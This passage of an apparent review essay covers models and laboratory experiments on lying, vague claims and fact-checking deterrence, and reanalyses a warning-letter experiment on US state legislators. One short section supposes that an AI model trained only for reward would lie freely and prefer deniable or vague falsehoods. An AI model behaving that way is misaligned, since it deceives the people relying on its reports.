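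This deterrent depends on checks revealing only whether a claim is true. If a check revealed the sender's actual record, an exposed liar would get the rating he deserved and lose nothing by having lied. Sadakane and Tam prove that senders would then volunteer no information, and the receiver would have to check every claim. If each check cost 0.01, the receiver's average loss would be 0.01, compared with 0.009 under true-or-false checks. They offer this as a reason for fact-checkers to publish verdicts on politicians' statements instead of explaining the policy issues behind them.

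However, fact-checkers usually publish their evidence along with the verdict. A check of the minister's false claim would report the true figure of 8 percent, so voters would not need to assume the worst. The deterrent is therefore probably weaker in practice than in the model, unless voters also punish the lie itself.

The receiver also checks far more often than fact-checkers do. When *c* is 0.01 and senders care about their average rating, the receiver checks the highest claim about 85 percent of the time. If the checking rate in the 40 percent example fell to 2 percent and the ratings stayed the same, a middling sender would lie, because they would average 0.53 by making the high claim and 0.375 by being vague.

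The three-group result requires evenly distributed records, a *c* below 1/4, and a sender and receiver with no common interests. With other distributions, a vague claim can be worth checking. Sadakane and Tam give an example in which 80 percent of senders have a record of 0, 10 percent have 0.8 and 10 percent have 1, and a check costs 0.2025. A claim to have exactly 0.8 is never worth checking, because a check could save the receiver at most 0.16. If the best two groups both claim to have "0.8 or 1", their average is 0.9, and a check can be worth its cost. The receiver then checks this claim every time. A check can prove this imprecise claim false, but it could not do the same for the minister's remark about patients getting care sooner.

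Vague claims can come from liars as well as from speakers with middling facts. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) models a speaker who wants an investigator to acquit them. It starts from the observation that truth-tellers give precise details, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. By contrast, in Sadakane and Tam's best equilibrium, liars are precise because they need to pass for the speakers with the best records. How much listeners should discount a vague claim therefore depends on who has reason to make one.

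### When cheaper checks lead to less disclosure

In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a sender commits to an honest public report, such as an independent evaluation, on a proposal, so lying plays no part. The audience can also pay to check. A more informative report costs the sender more. The cost is κ (kappa), the price of disclosure, times the variance of the audience's belief after the report.

After the report, the audience puts some probability *μ* on the proposal being good. Before deciding, each member can learn the truth at a cost, and these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/*r*, so a higher *r* means lower costs. Members who don't check accept the proposal if *μ* is at least 1/2. When *μ* is below 1/2, on average a share *rμ*² of the audience checks, finds that the proposal is good and accepts it. When *μ* is at least 1/2, on average a share *r*(1 − *μ*)² checks, finds that it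 is bad and rejects it. Checking therefore helps the sender after an unfavorable report and hurts the sender after a favorable one.

The October 2026 version of the paper shows that cheaper checks can move disclosure in either direction. If κ is below 2, the sender discloses the same amount or more, because a more convincing favorable report gives the audience less reason to check. If κ is above 2, the sender discloses the same amount or less. A favorable report then leaves the audience just willing to accept, at *μ* = 1/2, and an unfavorable one leaves *μ* at

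1/2 − √((1 − *r*/2)/(κ − *r*)),

or at zero if this is negative. Once the formula gives a value above the prior, the sender reveals nothing.

For example, suppose the prior is 0.3 and κ is 3. When the highest cost of a check is 1, an unfavorable report proves that the proposal is bad. When the highest cost falls to 0.67, the report leaves a 9 percent chance that the proposal is good, and at 0.56 it leaves a 21 percent chance. Below about 0.52, the sender discloses nothing. Hedged bad news hurts the sender less than clear bad news, and it leaves some people willing to check.

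A κ of 2 is fairly high. With a prior of 0.3, full disclosure would cost the sender 0.42, where acceptance by the whole audience is worth 1. The result seems more relevant to a ministry deciding whether to pay for an evaluation than to a minister deciding whether to quote an existing figure.

The cutoff of 2 also assumes that everyone needs the same probability to accept. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, checks add exactly as many acceptances as they remove. A sender who must pay anything to disclose then reveals nothing, however cheap checks are.

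### Penalizing untruth or penalizing deception

A checker might try to prevent these evasions by penalizing statements that mislead, even when they are literally true. PolitiFact's Half True rating does this to some extent. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares a penalty for literal untruth with a penalty for misleading, and finds that they have opposite effects on how much listeners learn.

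Their model assumes that language is imperfect. Suppose that waiting lists have fallen by 8 percent under the official definition, but that half of the fall came from reclassifying patients. "8 percent" is then literally true and gives the wrong impression. In the model, *s* is what the speaker knows, *s* + *x* is the literally correct statement, and *x* is the quirk of definition that separates them. A speaker who reports *r* gets

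*P*(*r*) − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P*(*r*) − *E*)².

*P*(*r*) is the listener's estimate of the truth after hearing the report, and the speaker wants this estimate to be high. *E* is the estimate the listener would make with the speaker's information. The penalty for untruth is *c*, which earlier meant the cost of a check, and the penalty for misleading is *e*.

In equilibrium, the listener's estimate rises by *β* for each unit added to the report, where *β* is the positive solution of

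*eβ*² + (*c*Δ − *eλ*)*β* − *c* = 0.

Here *λ* measures how accurate the speaker's information is, and Δ is the variance of literally correct statements divided by the variance of the truth. The table gives results for a speaker who knows the truth exactly (*λ* = 1) and a language whose quirks, which average zero, have the same variance as the truth (Δ = 2).

| Penalty for untruth *c* | Penalty for misleading *e* | Average exaggeration | Listener's remaining uncertainty |
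|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |

A higher penalty for untruth keeps the speaker close to the official figure, including its quirks, so the listener learns less. A higher penalty for misleading makes the speaker correct for those quirks. The listener then relies more on the report, so the speaker gains more from exaggerating. The listener expects the average exaggeration and subtracts it, so it doesn't mislead. A fact-checker who compared statements with official figures could therefore find larger errors even as the public became better informed.

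Without a penalty for misleading, raising the penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration but leaves the listener's uncertainty at 50 percent. But if the language had no quirks, a large enough penalty for untruth would by itself produce nearly exact reports. The results also depend on the quantities being normally distributed and on equilibria in which reports and beliefs follow linear rules.

The model doesn't include a probability of being checked or let the speaker be vague or silent, although silence could matter a great deal. With a fixed penalty for misleading, reports become fully informative as the penalty for untruth shrinks toward zero, but exaggeration and the speaker's expected penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that such a speaker would refuse to communicate if allowed to. Among policies that come close to full information, the one with the lowest expected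 penalties for the speaker combines a very high penalty for misleading with a moderate penalty for untruth.

A penalty for misleading listeners is also harder to apply than a penalty for untruths, because the checker must work out what listeners came to believe and what they would have believed if they had known what the speaker knew. To penalize an untruth, the checker only has to compare the statement with the official figure.

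## Laboratory experiments that set the chance of being caught

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter draws a card or a colored ball, so she knows the truth behind every message, and she tells the players how likely a false one is to be exposed. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many false claims escape the checkers or how likely speakers think a check is. The experimenter also sets the reward for a successful lie and the penalty for exposure. Because she sees every message, she can tell whether a player who stops lying tells the truth instead, stays silent or says something vague.

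### Lying when nobody checks

People lie less than they profitably could. In the standard test, which *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes, participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the result they report, for example $50 for a six and nothing otherwise. Nobody can catch them lying, yet many forgo the money. Economists call this aversion to lying. *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* (Sun and Papadokonstantaki, 2023) cites Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond's 2019 analysis of 90 such experiments. On average, people reported neither the truth nor the most profitable lie, which the three researchers attribute to a wish to be honest and a wish to look honest.

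Some apparent honesty seems to come from doubt that a lie would be believed, rather than from a dislike of lying. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had 276 students in San Diego choose between recording a video about a real news story and one about an invented story. In one version, a true video earned $10 and a false one $20, but only if a viewer believed it, and 67 percent of the students chose the truth. When they were paid the same sums whether or not the viewer believed them, only 18 percent did. A dislike of lying should have restrained students in both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference.

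The students seem to have overrated how persuasive the truth is. In a companion experiment, senders expected viewers to believe 67 percent of true videos and 51 percent of false ones, but viewers believed 56 and 52 percent. People may also mind an invented story less when nothing depends on anyone believing it, so the gap between 67 and 18 percent probably overstates the effect of this mistake.

### Flagging some of the lies

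In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested Min and Ederer's prediction that senders lie more as detection improves. A ball is drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns $2 for guessing the right color. The sender commits to how often to report each color truthfully, and the receiver sees those rates along with the message. A computer flags false messages with a probability *q* of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. The 240 players, all students at Utah State University, each faced one value of *q* for 20 paid rounds, with a new partner every round.

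The table shows the model's predictions for this urn. The last column shows how often receivers would be right if senders ignored the flags and called half the blue balls red at every *q*.

| Chance of a flag *q* | Predicted share of blue balls called red | Receivers right if senders follow the prediction | Receivers right if senders always lie about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
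| 25% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 75% | 93% | 80% | 92% |

Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying as *q* increased. Most receivers drew sensible conclusions from the messages and flags, so the flags helped them, as in the last column.

The senders didn't lie less either, even when the computer flagged three lies in four. This counts against the deterrent hypothesis, but deterrence was unlikely in this game because a flagged lie carried no further penalty, as in Min and Ederer's model.

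Samad and Rentschler attribute the result to aversion to lying, to senders who are less sophisticated than the model assumes, or to senders who don't expect receivers to reason well. As *q* rises, each lie succeeds less often but troubles the conscience just as much, so aversion could offset the model's incentive to lie more and keep the rate flat. If the senders instead failed to work out their best strategy, speakers with more practice might start to lie more. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and with 30 senders at each value of *q*, it could have missed a modest change.

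### Flagging careless publishers

A publisher can also spread falsehoods without lying, by not trying to find out what is true. *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) studied this with 201 students. Neither player sees the ball. The sender, who represents a news publisher, buys an accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, and the computer then sends a message that is correct with that probability. An accuracy of 50 percent is free, 75 percent costs $2.50 and 100 percent costs $10.

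The receiver sees the message and its accuracy and can affirm it, as a reader might share an article. The receiver gains $10 for affirming a true message and loses $10 for affirming a false one. The sender earns $10 if the message is affirmed, whether it is true or false. In the fact-checking version, a filter deletes a quarter of the false messages before the receiver sees them, and a sender whose message is deleted has to buy accuracy again. In the competition version, two senders pay for accuracy and the receiver can affirm only one of them. Everyone played 20 rounds with changing roles and partners, and was paid for one round.

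| Version | Average accuracy bought | False share of affirmed messages |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| Fact-checking | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Competition | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Both | 78.7% | 15.7% |

Fact-checking made no significant difference to the accuracy that senders bought. Receivers affirmed fewer false messages, but the filter alone accounts for nearly all of that drop. At an average accuracy of 75.4 percent, removing a quarter of the false messages would leave about 20 percent of the remaining messages false, compared with about 26 percent without a filter.

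The theory had predicted that senders would buy less accuracy, because a receiver who wants to be 70 percent sure can accept a message bought at 64 percent accuracy once a filter has removed some of the false ones. But the receivers didn't lower their standards, which may be why the senders didn't buy less accuracy.

The filter also gave senders little reason to become more accurate. At 75 percent accuracy, the chance of a deletion is a quarter of a quarter, or about 6 percent, and the repeated purchases add only 17 cents to the expected cost, whereas raising accuracy to 80 percent costs $1.10. Competition worked better because a slightly less accurate sender could lose the whole $10.

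Rentschler and Samad conclude that fact-checking weakens the effect of competition, but the evidence for this is shaky. The paper gives the p-value for the difference in accuracy between competition alone and competition with checks as 0.012 in one place and 0.189 in another.

Receivers in this game could not remember which senders had misled them. Rentschler and Samad expect that checks would improve accuracy if receivers could remember this. The chance of a check was also high. In a working version of the paper, Samad and Rentschler (2023) explain that they wanted a chance that was significant but far from certain, and that fact-checkers probably examine a fairly small share of real articles.

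### When the victim remembers

Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, did let receivers remember. Their participants, mostly students in Lyon, played project managers and investors. A manager sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reports a number of stars to the investor. The investor then keeps 100 tokens or invests them. Finally, the computer turns over one of the three cards for both to see. An investment returns 300 tokens if that card has a star and 30 if it is blank. The manager gets 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows.

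The turned card acts as the check. A blank card exposes a manager who claimed three stars. A blank is certain if the manager has no stars, and the chance is two-thirds with one star and one-third with two. A claim of two stars is consistent with either a star or a blank, so a manager with one star or none can claim two and no single card will prove the lie. Tergiman and Villeval call this a deniable lie, which, unlike a vague claim, is precise and false.

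In one version, 84 players changed partners every round, while in the other, 78 players kept the same partner for all 27 rounds. A given lie was equally likely to be revealed in both versions, but the investor could punish the manager who had told it only in fixed pairs. The table shows what managers announced. A few announced fewer stars than they had, so some columns add up to less than 100 percent.

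| Stars the manager saw | Announcement | Changing pairs | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Truth | 30% | 57% |
| | Deniable lie | 45% | 42% |
| | Detectable lie | 25% | 1% |
| One | Truth | 28% | 50% |
| | Deniable lie | 44% | 46% |
| | Detectable lie | 26% | 3% |
| Two | Truth | 65% | 83% |
| | Detectable lie | 35% | 16% |

The riskiest lies nearly disappeared in fixed pairs, while deniable lies stayed about as common as before and true announcements made up most of the difference. The untrue share of all announcements fell from 50 to 31 percent. These averages suggest a more hopeful reading than Tergiman and Villeval's description of managers substituting deniable lies for detectable ones.

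The evidence for substitution is stronger in the data on individual managers. In fixed pairs, 47 percent of the managers who lied told only deniable lies and reported three stars truthfully, compared with 9 percent in changing pairs. Managers in fixed pairs also told deniable lies more often with practice, in 36 percent of the possible cases in the first nine rounds and 55 percent in the last nine.

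Investors' reactions explain why managers were careful. In fixed pairs, investors invested 16 percent of the time in the round after they caught a lie, compared with 63 percent after a blank card that exposed no lie. In changing pairs, the figures were 54 and 63 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers in changing pairs kept telling lies that the card could expose, even though investors caught four out of five liars at least once. This supports the models' idea that deterrence depends mainly on a penalty for being caught.

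The effect also grew with the risk of being caught. Among managers who lied at least once, fixed pairs reduced lies by 95 percent when discovery was certain, by 92 percent when the chance of discovery was two-thirds, and by 60 percent when it was one-third. The experiment did not test a 2 percent chance, but the pattern suggests that it would reduce lying much less.

Investors only partly saw through the deniable lies. They invested less often after a claim of two stars than they had in a practice game where a computer always told the truth. But they didn't systematically punish managers whose claims of two stars were repeatedly followed by blank cards, although a long run of blanks is good evidence of lying. In fixed pairs, managers who stuck to deniable lies earned more than the other liars.

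### Hiding the message from the checker

A speaker can also use vagueness to get a message past the checker to an audience that understands it. In *What happens in vagueness* (2025), a schemer and an accomplice can work together to take money from a third player, the mark. When a fourth player, the cop, was watching, schemers more often chose the message "Some things are better left unsaid", and the accomplice usually still joined them. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages, which were vaguer when the cop was watching but still worked.

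The accomplice gained from taking the hint, so this result applies best to speakers whose audience wants to understand them. A politician hinting at a rumor to loyal supporters may be one. The result applies less well to a minister trying to impress undecided voters, who have no reason to read the most favorable figure into a vague remark.

Speakers can also evade punishment by pretending not to know the truth. Tergiman and Villeval cite a 2017 experiment by Khalmetski and colleagues in which the threat of punishment did not increase truth-telling when senders could claim ignorance.

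### Vague claims that stay true

Sun and Papadokonstantaki measured how many people prefer a misleading truth to a lie when both are available. Each of 231 students saw a random number from 1 to 10, was asked to report it, and earned half the reported number in dollars. In one task they had to report a single number, and in the other they could report several, with a computer picking one at random for payment. A student who saw a 3 would earn $1.50 for saying so and $5 for falsely reporting 10. Reporting "3 or 10" would be true and earn $3.25 on average.

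For 97 of the students, the researchers could see the true number but not who had reported it. In this group, 43 percent lied when they had to be precise and 31 percent when they could be vague. Of the 16 students who switched from a lie to the truth, 15 had claimed a 10 when they had to be precise. Yet the average report rose from 7.6 to 8.1 when students could be vague, because those who had already been honest added higher numbers to the true one. So although fewer students lied, an audience that took the reports at face value would have been further from the truth.

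Students were more likely to give vague reports when the experimenter knew their names (75 percent) than when they were anonymous (about half). The identifiable students also avoided transparent tricks such as "3 or 10" and more often gave an unbroken range. The experimenter could not see their true numbers, so they could not be caught and were apparently protecting their image. Nobody had to act on these reports, so the experiment does not show whether the vagueness would have fooled anyone.

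In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters tested how an audience responds to vague claims. A leader and a follower decide in turn whether to contribute to a shared project, and only the leader knows whether its value is low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value both gain if both contribute, but the follower would do better to let the leader contribute alone. Leaders frequently exaggerated the value when they had to be precise, but when they could be vague, they turned to vague messages at the intermediate value. Followers could have worked out that a vague message meant an intermediate value, but they didn't seem to notice and kept contributing. Their mistake benefited the pair in this game, unlike the mistake of voters who misjudge a minister's record.

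Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied receivers more closely, with 158 participants in Munich. The sender had a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high, while the receiver did best by guessing the exact number. Senders could not lie, as if checkers caught every lie. In the flexible version, the sender could name any range that contained the true number or stay silent. In the precise version, the sender could only give the exact number or stay silent. Both players learned the true number after each of the 15 rounds.

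A sender with a 2 does best by saying "between 2 and 5". A skeptical receiver guesses the lowest number in that range, 2, while a naive one guesses the midpoint, 3.5. The most common messages matched the best strategy almost exactly, except that senders with a 1 more often said nothing.

Deversi and colleagues class 57 percent of the receivers as sophisticated, because they hardly ever guessed the midpoint, and the rest as naive. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up from the bottom of the range, while the true number was 13 percent of the way up. With experience, the average guess fell from 32 percent of the way up in the first five rounds to 19 percent in the last five. Receivers were still guessing too high at the end, even though they had learned the true number after every round, a prompt correction that voters rarely get.

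Banning vague messages reduced how often senders disclosed anything, from 75 percent of the time to 52 percent. Senders with a 0 or a 1 almost never disclosed when they had to be precise, and receivers overestimated the silent senders' numbers. Naive receivers' guesses were still about a quarter of a point closer to the truth under the precise rule. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance unless senders who played against their own interests are excluded.

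These results weaken the classic argument that listeners assume the worst about a vague or silent speaker. Many listeners do, but enough of them don't for speakers to benefit from being vague.

### Whether students can stand in for politicians

These experiments are a poor guide to how much the prospect of being fact-checked changes what politicians claim. Students in the laboratory risk a few dollars, far less than a minister whose career is at stake. The lowest chance of exposure for a detectable lie in any of these experiments was 25 percent, far above the rate at which fact-checkers examine most politicians' claims.

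The penalty for being caught also differs. An investor in Lyon who caught a lie had lost money to it or could easily have done so, and had no loyalty to the liar. Voters often support a party, and the 2020 study that Min and Ederer cite found that fact-checks hardly changed how people meant to vote. Experiments with fixed pairs may therefore overstate how strongly exposure deters politicians, unless politicians fear their colleagues or the press more than they fear voters.

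The laboratory is a better guide to the direction in which speakers move when they might be checked. Practice made the players in Lyon and Munich more evasive, and politicians have had far more practice, often with professional help. Higher stakes probably have the same effect. Tergiman and Villeval note that larger rewards increase lying in games with a receiver, although they don't make people tell bigger lies in die-roll experiments. They set the gain from lying high enough to outweigh most players' moral qualms because they thought this was closer to real financial misconduct. Politicians would therefore probably use deniable and vague claims at least as readily as the students did.

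### Speakers with no aversion to lying

Some of these findings would not hold for a speaker who cares only about the reward. An AI model trained to score well may not share the human dislike of lying, although its training may also teach it to be honest. In Sun and Papadokonstantaki's task, a speaker who cared only about the reward would report 10 every time, because that pays most and carries no risk. The fall in lying from 43 to 31 percent can therefore only come from people's dislike of lying or their concern for how they look. The leaders in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' game probably chose to be vague for similar reasons, since exaggerating had also worked when they had to be precise.

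Samad and Rentschler's finding that the rate of lying stayed steady under flags is the least safe to generalize. If an aversion to lying kept the rate steady, a committed speaker without that aversion could lie more as flags became more frequent, as Min and Ederer predict.

The results that follow from the payoffs alone should carry over more easily. Senders in Munich could not lie, and they were vague because vagueness raised the receiver's guess. Managers in Lyon avoided lies that the card could expose because exposure lost them their investor. A speaker without scruples would have the same reasons to be vague and to avoid lies that could be exposed. It might also tell more deniable lies than people did, since about half of the managers with one star or none in fixed pairs told the truth even though a deniable lie would usually have paid better.

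## Warning letters to American state legislators

Nyhan and Reifler tested the deterrent hypothesis outside the laboratory by sending warning letters to American state legislators in the eleven weeks before the November 2012 elections. Legislators sent the letters were about half as likely as the others to have their accuracy publicly questioned. The experiment has been influential, but its main result depends on only 27 legislators whose accuracy was publicly questioned.

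### Who got which letter

Some commentators had already dismissed fact-checking as ineffective by then, at least in presidential races. A pollster for one candidate said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers". Nyhan and Reifler answered that politicians might make even more false claims if nobody checked them. They also expected state legislators to be easier to deter than presidential candidates. The press rarely covers state legislators, so one bad rating makes up a larger share of what voters hear about them. They also have less money for advertising. Many have few or no staff, so they may open their own mail.

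The experiment covered nine of the eleven states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate: Florida, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. Nyhan and Reifler left out Georgia and New Hampshire because they worked there. They sorted the 1,169 legislators into 69 blocks by state, party, chamber, previous PolitiFact ratings, fundraising and vote share in the last election, then randomly assigned the legislators in each block to groups. *The Effects of Fact-Checking Threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2013), an early report on the experiment, lists 392 legislators in the treatment group, 386 in the placebo group and 391 in the control group.

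In the treatment letter, Nyhan and Reifler told legislators that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state and said they were studying how elected officials reacted to it. They wrote that "Politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk", but only if someone exposes the lies. Their questions included whether campaigns use bad ratings in attack advertisements and whether legislators would lose their seats over a false statement. They enclosed two Pants on Fire articles from PolitiFact Georgia, balanced by party, as examples of "the type of coverage that you might expect to receive" for a false or unsupported claim.

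People sometimes change their behavior just because they know researchers are watching, which is called the Hawthorne effect. To account for this, Nyhan and Reifler wrote to the placebo group about their study of the accuracy of legislators' political statements, without mentioning fact-checkers or consequences. They sent the control group nothing. They mailed the placebo group and the group warned about fact-checkers on August 23, September 18 and October 12, each time sending copies to both the capitol and district addresses.

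### What the researchers counted

Nyhan and Reifler used two measures, both covering August 24 to Election Day on November 6. The first was whether PolitiFact's affiliate had rated any of the legislator's statements Half True or worse. The second was whether anyone had questioned the legislator's accuracy in the news. For the second measure, a research assistant who did not know the group assignments searched LexisNexis for each legislator's name within 50 words of any of more than 90 terms, such as "false", "exaggerate" and "hornswoggle". The assistant then recorded whether an article or blog post disputed a specific factual claim. In a test of this coding, two coders agreed 95 percent of the time.

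The table shows how many legislators in each group were criticized. Nyhan and Reifler report only rates when they separate the placebo and control groups, so the counts for those two groups are inferred from the rates.

| Group | Legislators | Negative PolitiFact rating | Accuracy questioned in the news | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment letters | 392 | 4 (1.0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| Placebo letters | 386 | 9 (2.3%) | 5 (1.3%) | 14 (3.6%) |
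| No letters | 391 | 5 (1.3%) | 3 (0.8%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Placebo and no letters combined | 777 | 14 (1.8%) | 8 (1.0%) | 22 (2.8%) |

Nyhan and Reifler compare the treatment group with the other two groups taken together. On the combined measure, the share of legislators facing criticism was 1.6 percentage points lower in the treatment group, a relative difference of 55 percent.

### How easily chance could produce the result

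A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the letters had no effect. Nyhan and Reifler report one-sided p-values, which count only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test, which would also count an increase in criticism, seems better here because Min and Ederer's model predicts more lying when detection improves, and a letter about politicians who lie might annoy its readers.

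| Outcome | Relative fall | One-sided p | Two-sided p | Two-sided p, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 44% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy questioned in the news | 75% | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| Either | 55% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.10 |

None of the two-sided results is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The effect on PolitiFact ratings alone, the most direct measure of fact-checking, is not significant even in a one-sided test. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts and avoids approximations that can be unreliable when events are this rare. In the paper's supplement, Nyhan and Reifler also report a logistic regression, another common method for yes-or-no outcomes, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.052 for the combined measure.

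The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from an 83 percent fall in the risk of criticism to an 18 percent rise. If six legislators in the treatment group had faced criticism instead of five, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.065. Nyhan and Reifler's 2013 report shows the effect of such small changes. It counted one fewer negative rating in each group, 3 against 13, and put the relative fall in the combined measure at 63 percent.

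Only 22 legislators in the comparison groups faced criticism, so any reduction smaller than the observed 55 percent would not have been statistically significant, even in a one-sided test. If the letters really reduced criticism by a quarter, an experiment of this size would have produced a significant result only about one time in five, and the estimate in those cases would have been at least twice the true effect. The 55 percent figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

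The placebo group is another reason for caution, because its members faced criticism almost twice as often as legislators who got no mail (3.6 percent against 2.0 percent). Nyhan and Reifler found no statistically significant difference between these two groups, so they combined them. The gap is probably due to chance, since a letter about a study of accuracy seems unlikely to make politicians careless. But it contributes a good deal to the headline result. When the treatment group is compared with the placebo group alone, the effect has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. When it is compared with the legislators who got no mail, the rate of criticism is only 38 percent lower (5 people against 8), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

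PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the campaign. According to the 2013 report, it rated none in Florida, Ohio or Virginia, perhaps because the presidential race took up the fact-checkers' time there. Those three states had 421 of the legislators, more than a third of the sample, so PolitiFact's ratings could show almost nothing about how they responded. Each state's legislators were spread evenly across the groups, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the experiment effectively smaller than it looks.

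### Criticism and accuracy

Nyhan and Reifler measured public criticism because they could not check every statement the legislators made. A legislator can make many false claims without being criticized, or be criticized for a true one. Of the nine articles and posts that questioned a legislator's accuracy, six were opinion pieces, columns or blog posts. The measure also included articles that cited earlier PolitiFact ratings, so some of the disputed claims may have been made before the letters were sent.

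The experiment measured how often other people publicly objected to what legislators said, which is evidence about dishonesty only if objections rise and fall with false claims. Some press accounts nevertheless treated the result as a measure of honesty. Pacific Standard's *Fact Checking Might Make Politicians More Honest* reported that the threat of checking may halve politicians' tendency to be dishonest.

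Nyhan and Reifler tested whether the letters had simply made legislators say less. They compared the share of legislators who received any PolitiFact rating, the number of news articles that mentioned each legislator without the accuracy-related search terms, and the number of pages on each legislator's website, which they had for 789 legislators.

| Measure | Average in the comparison groups | Difference in the treatment group | 95 percent confidence interval |
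|---|---|---|---|
| Any PolitiFact rating | 2.3% | −0.3 points | −2.1 to +1.5 points |
| News articles | 9.3 | +1.8 | −0.6 to +4.2 |
| Website pages | 21.4 | +0.1 | −6.1 to +6.2 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Nyhan and Reifler conclude that the letters changed what legislators said without suppressing their speech. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The number of news articles reflects how much journalists write about a legislator, not how much the legislator says. The researchers counted website pages a week after the election, and many of those pages were probably older than the letters. The results make it less likely that legislators generally said less, but a legislator could have dropped one false claim while talking as much as before.

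Vagueness would be even harder to detect with these measures. A legislator who replaced a false figure with a vague remark could appear in as many articles and fill as many website pages as before, and would seem to have become more accurate. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge in a note that legislators may have responded by making fewer specific factual claims. Testing this would have required coding the legislators' own statements, which they leave to future research.

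The possibility is serious, given how the Italian politicians responded to a published fact-check. A warning might have a similar effect, although it is milder than a bad rating.

The American data weakly suggest that legislators who were sent the warning letters kept making checkable claims and got more of them right. The published rates imply that PolitiFact rated 8 legislators in the treatment group and 18 in the other two groups combined, which is nearly the same share of each. If the letters had mainly made legislators vague or silent, PolitiFact should have found fewer claims to rate in the treatment group. But only 4 of the 8 got a negative rating, compared with 14 of the 18. With so few people, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

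### Low base rates, unread letters and spillovers

Nyhan and Reifler address the low base rate by comparing the effect with the largest one possible. The letters could have reduced criticism by at most 2.8 percentage points, from 2.8 percent to zero, so a fall of 1.6 points is more than half the maximum. They add that only a tiny fraction of politicians' inaccurate statements are publicly criticized. If false claims are much more common than criticism of them, the letters might have prevented many more false claims than the fall in criticism suggests.

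Comparing the effect with its maximum is reasonable, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. The argument about unobserved claims also holds only if false claims that nobody noticed fell in roughly the same proportion as those that drew criticism. A legislator who fears fact-checkers has much more reason to give up false claims they are likely to notice than those made to a friendly audience with no reporters present. The proportional fall in all false claims could therefore be much smaller than 55 percent.

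Nyhan and Reifler also note that they measured the effect of sending letters, although only legislators who read them could respond. If half of the recipients read them, the effect on readers would be twice the measured effect. The letters included a postcard for legislators to sign and return, and 21 percent of the treatment group returned it, compared with 34 percent of the placebo group. The researchers interpret the lower rate as a sign that the treatment letter displeased its recipients, which suggests that at least some of them had read it. Two legislators complained to an ethics board, and the researchers stopped writing to those two.

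Unread letters can support the argument only to a limited extent. If only the 21 percent who returned the postcard had read the treatment letter, it would have had to reduce their risk of criticism by about 7.4 percentage points to produce the estimated effect. But only 2.8 percent of the comparison groups faced any criticism, so these readers would have needed to start with more than two and a half times that risk. If readers started with the same risk as the comparison groups, at least 55 percent of the treatment group must have read the letter, even if it prevented all criticism of readers. The fewer legislators who read it, the more likely chance accounts for part of the estimated effect.

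Legislators might also have told colleagues about the letters. Nyhan and Reifler reduced this risk by running the experiment while the legislatures were out of session and members were dispersed across their districts. They argue that any spillover would probably make the measured effect too small, because colleagues who heard about the warning would become more careful too. A reviewer suggested that spillover could instead make the effect look too large, if legislators who learned that colleagues had not received the letter felt singled out and became more careful while those colleagues relaxed. Nyhan and Reifler consider this much less likely, which seems right.

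### A warning and a moral appeal

Even if the letters worked, fear of being checked may not be the reason. In a single letter, Nyhan and Reifler told legislators about PolitiFact, described the damage a bad rating could do, used the word "lie" and announced that they were studying how legislators reacted. Mattozzi and colleagues object that so many elements make it hard to attribute the result to fact-checking alone. Nyhan and Reifler concede part of this, writing that their design can't show whether the letter raised the perceived risk of making misleading claims, reminded legislators of norms about truthfulness, or did both.

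The placebo letter only partly solves the problem because, although it told legislators that researchers were studying accuracy, it did not mention lying or that anyone was studying their response to fact-checkers. A better comparison would include one letter with only the moral appeal and another with only the information about PolitiFact. A reminder to be honest doesn't require a fact-checker, so if the moral appeal worked just as well, the experiment would provide little evidence about deterrence.

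A large deterrent effect is also somewhat surprising under the simple rule that compares the gain from a false claim with the expected loss. PolitiFact rated about 2.2 percent of these legislators over the eleven weeks. If a legislator made 50 checkable claims during the campaign, a 2.2 percent chance of being rated once is about a 0.04 percent chance per claim. A false claim would then be worth making unless the loss from exposure was more than 2,000 times the gain. The average legislator in the sample had also won about 72 percent of the vote in the previous election, so many probably had little reason to fear losing their seat over one bad rating.

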